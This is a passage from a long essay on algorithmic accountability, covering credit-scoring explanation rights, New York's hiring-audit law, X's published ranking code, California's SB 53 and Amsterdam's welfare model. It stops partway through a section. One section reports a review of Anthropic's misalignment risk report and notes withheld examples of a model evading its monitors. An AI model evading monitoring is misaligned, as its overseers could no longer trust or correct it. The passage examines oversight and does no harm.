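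Several institutions made this possible. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets common rules for investigations, whose sole purpose is to prevent accidents. The NTSB investigates independently of the manufacturer and the regulator. The FAA can then require a repair to every aircraft of the same design. Pilots and mechanics can also report near misses confidentially to a NASA programme, so investigators can learn of hazards before they cause a crash.

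Computer scientists have also defended traceability as a deterrent. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) summarises a proposal by Weitzner and colleagues to make leaks of private data easy to trace and leave the legal system to punish those responsible. Aviation, by contrast, keeps its safety investigations apart from punishment, partly so that people will speak openly. Deterrence can conflict with openness, since an engineer who expects to be prosecuted has less reason to explain a bad decision.

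Aviation's institutions can also be too slow to act on dangers that accident records reveal. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, investigators recovered its flight recorder and soon found that faulty sensor data had triggered an automatic system. The FAA warned pilots but let the planes keep flying. Less than five months later, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia after a similar failure, bringing the death toll to 346. The FAA did not ground the fleet until after the second crash.

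Road testing in 2018 had an independent investigator, the NTSB, but no federal safety standards for automated driving. The AI agents had no equivalent of the NTSB or the FAA. OpenAI searched its own logs, chose when to tell Services Australia and decided what to change. The Australian government set up a taskforce only afterwards.

### What a case report leaves uncounted

A detailed case report can establish how one harm happened and disprove a general claim. The Tempe case shows that a system can record everything and still go unsupervised, and the Cruise case shows that a regulator may not see all the video a company has. A regulator cannot learn from either case how often such failures occur, because investigators choose serious accidents. OpenAI's 19 cases are also selective, since they include only what its reviewers found and the company published.

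Claims about what would have prevented an accident are also less certain than the reconstruction of it. The speeds recorded in Tempe are measurements, but Volvo's system avoided the 17 collisions in a simulation run by Volvo, which sold the system.

Records of uneventful trips could help fill the gap. Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and its operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. If the company had counted how often its software changed its classification of a person in the road, it might have found the fault before anyone died.

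## Explanations owed to the person affected, and whether they can act on them

Unlike an accident investigator, who can demand a company's records, a refused loan applicant usually has only a letter. Laws in Europe and the United States entitle the applicant to an explanation. Edwards and Veale feared that such rights would create an illusion of remedy, and there are now enough court cases to check that prediction.

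The main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It restricts decisions made by a machine alone that seriously affect someone. Where it permits such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can contest the result, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. They can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that this did not give people a right to an explanation of a particular decision, partly because only the regulation's non-binding preamble mentions such a right.

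### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that reading in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because a credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy.

CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK little except that it gave certain sociodemographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also given her a score that indicated very good credit, which was unlikely to be why the operator turned her down. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency and gave it two weeks to explain the logic or justify not doing so.

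By February 2022 the agency had disclosed nothing further, according to the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), Vienna's administrative court. The city office responsible for enforcing the ruling had refused to act because it thought the agency had already said enough. CK challenged that refusal, and the Vienna court asked a professor what a proper explanation would contain. He wanted CK to receive:

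- the personal data that the agency had used, such as her date of birth and address
- the formula that produced her score
- the value that the agency gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which that value would have stayed the same

To check that this account was true, he also wanted the agency to document at least 100 other people's scores from around the same time, or at least 25 that the court would choose. If the formula did not reproduce those scores, the agency would have to explain why, and if doubts remained, an expert would inspect its computers. This is a demanding test of faithfulness because an invented formula would have to match the scores of dozens of other people as well as CK's.

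### Why a formula is not enough

The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires. On 27 February 2025 the CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result in their own case. Even if the system is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used.

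Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. If Alder Bank sent a refused applicant its several million parameters, it would disclose everything and still break the law. Cedar Bank's short sum might meet the standard, since most people can follow it. The CJEU suggested that a company could instead tell people how much different data would have changed the result.

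A company that claims information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied people access if it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

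The person affected therefore gets a short explanation they can understand, while an authority or court can examine the details that person can't follow. This is similar to the sealed lottery that Kroll and colleagues designed, in which a court can open the envelopes. But it only works if the authority or court actually checks the details. A short explanation is also easy to make up, as the "equal weighting" answer suggests.

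The CJEU interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. By late 2026 there was no public sign of a later ruling in CK's case. More than five years passed between the binding order to explain and the CJEU's judgment, and none of these courts was deciding whether she should get the phone contract.

### What other people have obtained

In May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment to another complaint, apparently against the same agency. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the agency denied having any specific score for the complainant, but the proceedings revealed that it had sent scores to companies in 2016 and 2018. The court rejected the agency's trade-secret claim because the agency had not identified the secrets or submitted them for review, despite repeated requests. Six and a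 half years after the agency's first inadequate reply, the court ordered it to provide an explanation within four weeks.

A third Austrian case came closer to a practical remedy. In October 2023 a customer applied for an energy contract and, within one minute, received a welcome email and a refusal. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, found that no human could have made the decision that quickly. The energy company had relied on a score from the credit agency KSV1870. After the customer threatened to sue over wrong or incomplete data, the agency rechecked his score by hand and improved it. The energy company offered him a contract on different terms in January 2024, but by then he had signed a more expensive one with a competitor.

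In September 2025 the authority gave both companies four weeks to explain which data had produced the score and how much each item mattered, in terms an average person could follow. It also barred the agency from scoring him for automated decisions without his consent. He got the better score by objecting to the data, long before he got the explanation. An explanation in October 2023 might have let him object before he signed the worse contract.

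The most specific order came from a regional court in Bavaria. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), one bank after another had refused a woman loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, mostly without giving reasons. The court ordered the credit agency to tell her, for each score it had sent to those banks, what the score would have been without each item of data. If removing similar items one at a time made no difference, the agency had to group them and give the score without the whole group.

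The grouping rule addresses a problem with feature attribution. Suppose a model uses two records of the same unpaid bill, and either is enough to lower the score. Removing only one changes nothing, so testing each record separately would make both seem irrelevant. The bill's effect appears only when both are removed together.

The court also awarded the woman €3,000 in damages, partly because the unexplained scoring had made her feel powerless. But it dismissed the rest of her claims and ordered her to pay three-quarters of the legal costs. She still had no loan, though she would now be able to see which entry to dispute.

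Austrian law has since become less favourable to claimants. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, held that an agency owes an explanation only if someone actually made a decision that significantly affected the person and relied heavily on the score. A mail-order company had looked up a customer's score in 2019, but the lower court had not established whether the company then refused him anything. Five years after the customer first asked for information in April 2021, the order in his favour was void.

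This rule has a sensible basis, since a score that nobody used has done no harm. But it could require people to prove that the score mattered before they can get the information they may need from the agency or the retailer to prove it. LG Bayreuth avoided this problem by presuming that companies that pay for scores rely on them, unless the agency can show otherwise. It still required the woman to say which applications had failed.

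### When an employee makes the final decision

The GDPR right to an explanation covers decisions made solely by machine. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU extended this to scores that largely determine what another company does. But a bank can still argue that the right doesn't apply because its staff weigh the score against other evidence.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people the right to ask for a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right applies even when a human makes the final choice, and the organisation that uses the system owes the explanation, not the company that built it.

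The right is limited to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, education and access to essential services, and it excludes safety components in critical infrastructure. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness are high-risk. Alder's model would therefore be covered, but Cedar's scorecard might not be, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it doesn't entitle anyone to have the decision changed.

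It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment moved the rules for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. The new date concerns Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. However, the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in Section 1, so a bank could argue that it has no "high-risk" system to explain until that rule applies.

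The makers' duty to give users the necessary information about a system is in Section 2, so it also starts in December 2027. Even if the earlier date is right, a bank that bought its model might not yet have the information it needs to answer.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a program makes the decision. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, describes the detailed rules, called Regulation B. The lender must state every principal reason for a refusal in specific terms. The reasons must describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored", but the lender need not explain how each one affected the result. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons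 is unlikely to help.

One method the commentary accepts is to name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. Suppose Cedar used this method for the applicant who scored 53 because of somebody else's missed payment, and suppose the average applicant earns £35,000, owes £8,000 and has 0.2 missed payments.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average points | Difference |
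|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −15 | −3 | −12 |
| Income | 30 | 35 | −5 |
| Debt | −12 | −16 | +4 |

The letter would give missed payments as the first reason and income as the second. A person who has never missed a payment would know what to dispute without seeing the scorecard or understanding the calculation.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces Regulation B, has changed its attitude to complex models as the political leadership has changed. Under the first Trump administration, it stressed the rule's flexibility and protected one company that was experimenting with new data. In May 2022, under Biden, it said a lender could not use the excuse that its technology was too complicated to understand. It also warned that reasons taken from a second model that only approximates the lender's model may not be accurate enough. Under that reading, Birch Bank's letters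 might not comply with the rule.

Such guidance can change with each administration, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation. An American borrower in 2026 therefore has a firmer right to specific reasons than a European one, without having to prove that a machine made the decision or wait for a court to define "meaningful". But the American duty doesn't include the right to have a human reconsider the refusal, which the GDPR often provides.

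### The cheapest change that alters the decision

The CJEU's suggestion of describing how different data would have changed the result resembles a 2017 proposal by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. They argued that companies could give these counterfactual explanations without revealing how the system works internally. The explanations were meant to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time.

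To find one, a program searches for an altered set of inputs, x′, that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f is the model and y′ is the output the applicant wants. The first term penalizes missing that output, and the program raises the term's weight, λ, until the result is close enough. The second term, d, measures the size of the change. Wachter and colleagues suggested calculating d by dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people, then adding up the results.

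Suppose Cedar's applicant has an income of £30,000, debts of £6,000 and one missed payment, which this time is real. The score is 53, below the 60 at which Cedar lends. Suppose also that incomes typically vary by £10,000, debts by £2,000 and missed payments by one.

| Change | New score | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Earn £7,000 more | 60 | 7,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.70 |
| One fewer missed payment | 68 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1.00 |
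| Owe £3,500 less | 60 | 3,500 ÷ 2,000 = 1.75 |

The program would choose the extra £7,000 of income. That is a 23% pay rise, which most people would find harder to get than £3,500 to pay off a debt. The program ranks it first only because incomes vary a lot between applicants. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several counterfactuals to choose from, which would help here.

### What the letter takes for granted

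Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan showed in 2020 that counterfactual explanations and American-style reasons both depend on assumptions that the recipient never sees. Several of these assumptions could affect Cedar's applicant.

A change in the data may not correspond to anything a person can do. For example, an applicant cannot undo a missed payment. But Cedar counts only the past three years, so an applicant who missed the payment two years ago can raise their score to 68 by waiting another year. Waiting may be the best advice available, and a search that alters inputs without considering time would not find it.

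An action can also change more than one input. Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays £7,000 more but has to borrow £4,000 for a car to get there. Their score falls from 53 to 52 (53 + 7 − 8). If they use their emergency savings to pay off debt, their score improves, but they may miss a payment if their boiler breaks.

The same change is far harder for some people than for others. An applicant with £3,500 in the bank can clear the debt in a day, while one who can spare £100 a month needs almost three years. The formula gives both a distance of 1.75. A lender could ask applicants which changes they could realistically make, but it would then need to collect more personal information.

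Finally, the rule may change while the applicant is following the advice. A search for the smallest change usually stops at the cut-off, leaving no margin. If Cedar raises the cut-off from 60 to 62 while the applicant is paying off the £3,500, they will do exactly what the letter described and be refused again. Cedar could prevent this by promising to honour its letters for a fixed period, but it would then have to make some loans under a rule it no longer trusts and accept that some people will reach the cut-off by gaming the score.

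### Why advice needs a causal model

Recourse is a change within a person's power that would turn an unfavorable decision into a favorable one. In 2020 and 2021, Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues argued that a counterfactual describes the situation a person needs to be in but not the actions that would get them there. To find those actions, the lender needs a causal model, a set of equations describing how a change in one thing affects the others.

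In their example, a lender adds a person's salary to five times their bank balance and approves the loan if the total is at least $225,000. A person with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = $200,000. If only the salary changes, it has to reach $100,000. Now suppose people save 30% of any extra salary. A rise to $85,000 then adds $3,000 to the balance, and the total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000. A rise of $10,000 is therefore enough, although the ordinary counterfactual puts it at $25,000.

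The applicant with the car loan has the opposite problem, because the side effects of the new job cancel its benefit. In both cases the counterfactual is true of the model but misleading as advice.

Lenders rarely know the right causal equations. Karimi and colleagues showed that without them nobody can guarantee that a recommended action will work, and they proposed looking for actions that will probably work. Even finding those requires evidence about what happens to people's debts when their pay rises, which a bank can't get from its scoring model.

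If a person wants to contest a past decision, a letter stating that the application would have succeeded without the missed payment only has to be accurate about the model. Counterfactual explanations like this are therefore better suited to appeals than to financial advice, and the CJEU considered appeals the main purpose of the GDPR right to an explanation.

### Evidence that people use these rights

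The strongest argument for these rights is that they expose wrong data, which often only the person affected can recognise. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with help from researchers. About 26% found an error that might matter, 21% got a credit agency to change a report, and 13% saw their credit score change as a result. In Germany, a paper from the Deutscher Bundestag (2020) cites an older ministry study that put the share of faulty credit data at 45%.

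The American participants benefited from seeing their records rather than from an explanation of how the score worked. The GDPR also separates access to personal data from explanation, and the CJEU noted that people can check the accuracy of their data under the general right of access. An explanation also shows them which of perhaps dozens of entries is worth disputing. The participants also had expert help, which most refused applicants don't have.

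It is less clear how many people act on their own. Austria's social ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), reported only isolated complaints about entries in credit databases, and it refers people who complain to the data protection authority. Errors may be rare, but many people may not know that a score caused their refusal, or may complain elsewhere. In the energy case, a privacy organisation represented the customer. People whose cases reach court also tend to be unusually determined, so their results are a poor guide to what an ordinary applicant would get.

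These rights may still help people who never use them. American legislators hoped in 1976 that lenders who had to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate. An officer at one lender told researchers that the duty to explain decisions makes developers ask whether they would be comfortable telling the world what their model relies on. A company has an interest in saying so, but O'Shaughnessy also reports that the rules make lenders cautious about algorithmic tools and may lead them to prefer more interpretable models.

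Other analysts whom O'Shaughnessy cites think the letters are rarely clear or useful enough for consumers to act on. Both views can be right, since having to write a reason can discipline lenders even if few borrowers learn much from reading it.

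## Public disclosure rules and what followed

Some rules require organisations to publish information for everyone rather than explain a decision to the person affected. O'Shaughnessy cites an account by Jacob Metcalf and colleagues in which accountability requires someone to supply information about a system, a forum to judge it, and consequences that follow from the judgment. A publication rule guarantees the information, but not the forum or the consequences.

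### New York's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores or sorts candidates for a job or promotion. Since July 2023, employers that use such a tool have had to hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates they use it. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.3 and still comply fully, although the figure might be used against the employer in a discrimination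 case.

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students searched for employers' audits and notices to candidates in the autumn of 2023. They searched as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

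The study can't show that about 95% of employers broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Whether an employer needs an audit therefore depends on how much weight it gives the software, even if another employer uses the same product. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it did not apply to them.

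An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have hidden the audit on an obscure page. It might also have paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Because of it, they could count the employers that complied but couldn't tell how many didn't.

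Some evidence suggests that employers withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This can be rational, because not posting an audit risks a city fine, while posting a bad one may invite a federal lawsuit.

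### What the posted audits contained

A larger collection of audits gave less favorable results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports published by early November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500 list of the largest American companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure because one audit may contain dozens of ratios.

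Even a good ratio can mean little, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, suppose another 25 applicants did not state their sex. If all 25 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 125 = 0.32 and their ratio 0.64 instead of the published 0.8. If all 25 were women whom it advanced, the rate would be 65 ÷ 125 = 0.52 and the ratio 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the worst case wherever an audit gave the number of applicants with missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

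Some audits had almost no connection to real hiring. The law allows employers to pool their data with that of other companies that use the same tool, so the audit an employer posts on its website may include few or none of its own applicants. The law also allows test data when real data is scarce, and at least one auditor used scores from a random number generator. This happened partly because the city's rules were so loose. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

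Job seekers were supposed to use the audits to avoid biased employers. None of the reports Wright and colleagues found explained enough to guide that choice, and no law requires employers to publish the same figures for human recruiters. An applicant who avoids a tool with a ratio of 0.75 might instead be screened by a manager whose ratio is 0.6.

### Enforcement, and the position in 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied on complaints. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department had looked at 32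 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) also reports that complaints were few. A likely reason is that rejected candidates usually can't tell whether an employer used a tool, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and has since gained more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* advised companies to inventory their hiring tools before the department contacted them. The New York City Council's *Local Law No.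 25* also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. Stronger enforcement would produce more audits but would not by itself fill in the missing data or set a minimum ratio.

The law did change some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes employers that stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using them for its New York jobs. Nobody measured how fairly the people who replaced the software treated candidates, so it is unclear whether candidates benefited.

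### X's ranking code

In March 2023 Twitter, which became X that summer, published much of the code that chooses posts for its main feed. Nobody had required it to. The system first gathers about 1,500 candidate posts. A neural network then estimates the probability that the reader will take each of ten actions, and the system adds these up with a weight for each action:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

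Twitter published the weights it was using that April. A like counted 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report for abuse −369. Suppose a reader has a 20% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. Post A's score is 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.235. Post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so its score is 0.5 × 0.05 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.43 and it ranks higher. If the reader also has a 0.1% chance of reporting post B, its score drops to 0.061. The weights look extreme partly because Twitter had originally set them so that rare and common actions contributed about equally.

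Outsiders could learn from this what the company had decided to reward, and that posts by paying subscribers got a boost. They found labels in the code that identified whether an author was a Democrat, a Republican or the company's owner, Elon Musk. Engineers said the labels served only to collect statistics. The company removed them, a small change that followed directly from publication.

Outsiders couldn't calculate the score of a real post, because Twitter withheld the roughly 48 million parameters and the training data of the network that produced the probabilities. It also left out code for advertising and for detecting abuse. Many of the published settings were defaults that engineers could override, and the release didn't show how the system had worked in the past. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer had reported that engineers were multiplying the reach of Musk's own posts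 by up to 1,000. Nobody could confirm or refute this from the code released six weeks later.

In January 2026, X released code for a redesigned system in which a model based on Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI, had replaced nearly all the hand-written rules. The code still showed the structure of the formula, but this time X left out the weights on the actions as well as the parameters of the live model. More of the system's behaviour now came from training, so releasing the code revealed less about it than before.

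Researchers learned more about the feed's effects by examining what it showed people. In February 2023, before any code was public, Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited Twitter users and compared the posts the algorithm chose for them with the newest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest posts, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. Reading the code could not have revealed these percentages. Meanwhile, X was making this research harder by charging high prices for data that academics had once received free. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of EU law, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

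### Duties on the leading AI developers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it
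- publish a report with each new model, including a summary of the risk assessment and how far outside evaluators were involved
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger
- send the same office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally

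A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition of a critical incident is also narrow, and OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal probably would not have met it because nobody was injured.

SB 53 distinguishes between audiences more carefully than Local Law 144 does. Companies publish their frameworks and model reports but send incident reports to the state in confidence. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must give a reason and keep the full text for five years. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case against a company for breaking its own framework, and the fine can be up to $1 million per violation.

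Outsiders can hold a company to the promises it publishes. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group could spot the mismatch from public documents, but it would have needed internal ones to establish what OpenAI had done.

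The Foundation Model Transparency Index tracks how much AI companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check for 100 kinds of information about each company and its main model, and award a point for each kind disclosed. The average score was 37 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024, after the researchers invited companies to submit reports and many disclosed new details. It fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used and the effects of their models on the world.

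The decline is hard to interpret because the researchers had revised the indicators and added companies that tended to score low. Much like IEEE 7001, the index also measures whether a disclosure exists, so a company earns the point for describing its risk assessment even if the assessment was careless.

### What a reviewer saw and the public did not

In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of a risk report by Anthropic. The company had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

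METR had also seen examples, missing from the public version, that led it to believe Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of every published page would therefore have come away with too favourable a view of that monitoring.

This is a strong argument for giving a qualified reviewer access to what a company withholds. The company can have good reasons to withhold it, since a description of how a model evaded its monitors could help someone repeat the evasion. A reviewer can consider the examples without making them public. SB 53 requires companies to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any.

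One review can't establish how often the withheld evidence is worse than the published evidence. Readers also have to take METR's word for what the examples contained, and a reviewer who needs the company's permission to see the evidence may hesitate to offend it. In New York, the official reviewer found one problem where the comptroller's staff found at least 17. The staff could recheck the reviewer's work, and academics could do their own, because employers had posted the audits. Publication lets outsiders catch problems that a lazy reviewer misses, though a reviewer who can see unpublished evidence is still a safeguard against selective publication.

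The Knight Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* objects to expert review on other grounds. It argues that experts who check whether a system follows its rules may never ask whether the government should use it at all, and that people need public information to decide that question. It criticises Kroll and colleagues, who designed the sealed lottery, for leaving the public out. Its model is the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, under which anyone can request American government records without giving a reason.

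According to the essay, businesses make the overwhelming majority of requests under that law, often to learn about competitors. The law also generally doesn't cover records that contractors hold. One study found 157 uses of AI in federal agencies, and nearly half came from outside companies or partnerships with them. The essay therefore proposes that governments make openness a condition of their contracts. That would make the information available to the public, but the Act's history gives little reason to expect ordinary citizens to be the main users of that information.

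### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known success of a public disclosure rule is restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County. In late 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens in Los Angeles. Within weeks the county adopted a rule requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection near the entrance: A for 90 points or more out of 100, B for 80 to 89, and C for 70 to 79. Inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, but few diners had seen the results.

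In a 2003 paper, the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the effects of publishing restaurants' hygiene grades. Hygiene scores rose, and restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to them, with A restaurants gaining customers relative to the rest. Some of the rise probably came from inspectors scoring generously, since suspiciously many restaurants scored 90 or just above. Jin and Leslie concluded that kitchens had also become cleaner.

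Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil use this case in *Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of 18 disclosure policies, to explain when disclosure works. They describe a cycle in which people notice the information and choose differently because of it, and the organisation notices their choices and improves to win them back. The information must matter to people and reach them in a simple form when and where they decide, and they need real alternatives. The organisation must be able to tell why it is losing them, and must gain more by improving than by hiding or distorting the figures. Fung, Graham and Weil also want accurate, comparable measures, penalties for false reports, and groups that use the information on people's behalf.

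Diners who see a C on a restaurant can choose one with an A, and the owner can see that customers are staying away. A job seeker in New York has to search a company's website for a table of ratios and may have no other offer, and the employer never learns who decided not to apply. X's code is no more useful to the feed's users, because they can't compare its formula with that of a rival that publishes nothing. Disclosures by AI developers might work better with business customers, who can compare suppliers and ask for changes, than with the public.

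### What would have happened anyway

Jin and Leslie also reported that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. For years this was the most striking evidence that a disclosure rule had prevented physical harm. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues reexamined the finding with better data. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards in any case. When Ho's team applied the same method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

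This criticism weakens the evidence that fewer people fell ill more than the evidence that restaurants and diners responded. Jin and Leslie had a comparison group, though it turned out to be a poor one. There is none for New York's hiring law, which took effect across the whole city on one day. There is also no record of which employers used the tools beforehand, and no central collection of results since. If hiring became fairer after 2023, the cause could have been the law, a change in the job market or better software, and even if it became less fair, the law might still have prevented something worse. Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can know whether the law has reduced discrimination.

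Observing a law in operation can still answer simpler questions. The students' search showed that a determined applicant usually can't find an audit, and the comptroller's calls showed that complaints were misdirected. Neither finding needs a control group, because each concerns a step that must work before the law can help applicants through audits or complaints. Deterrence is harder to observe because an employer that quietly drops a biased tool leaves no record.

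Better evidence would require planning before a law takes effect. Cunningham and Witt report that Connecticut will require employers to notify candidates about hiring tools from October 2027, but will not require a bias audit. Researchers could start collecting different groups' hiring rates now, both there and in neighbouring states, and continue for several years so that they don't mistake one unusual year for an effect of the law.

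## A test of openness in practice: Amsterdam's welfare model

Before Amsterdam let a model called Smart Check select welfare applications for investigation, it measured how often its own caseworkers wrongly singled out people from different groups, so that it could compare the model with them. New York never did this for hiring. Amsterdam was also unusually open. It chose a type of model that people can read, disclosed the model's 15 features and described the model in a public register. When Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city handed them over immediately.

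Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reproduces an investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

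In Amsterdam, a caseworker normally decides whether a welfare application needs investigation. Investigators can then demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. In more than half of cases, they find nothing wrong. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as preventing debt, because people who receive too much welfare have to pay it back.

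### How the model calculates a score

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which works like a more flexible version of Cedar Bank's scorecard. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, give the general formula. With 15 features it is:

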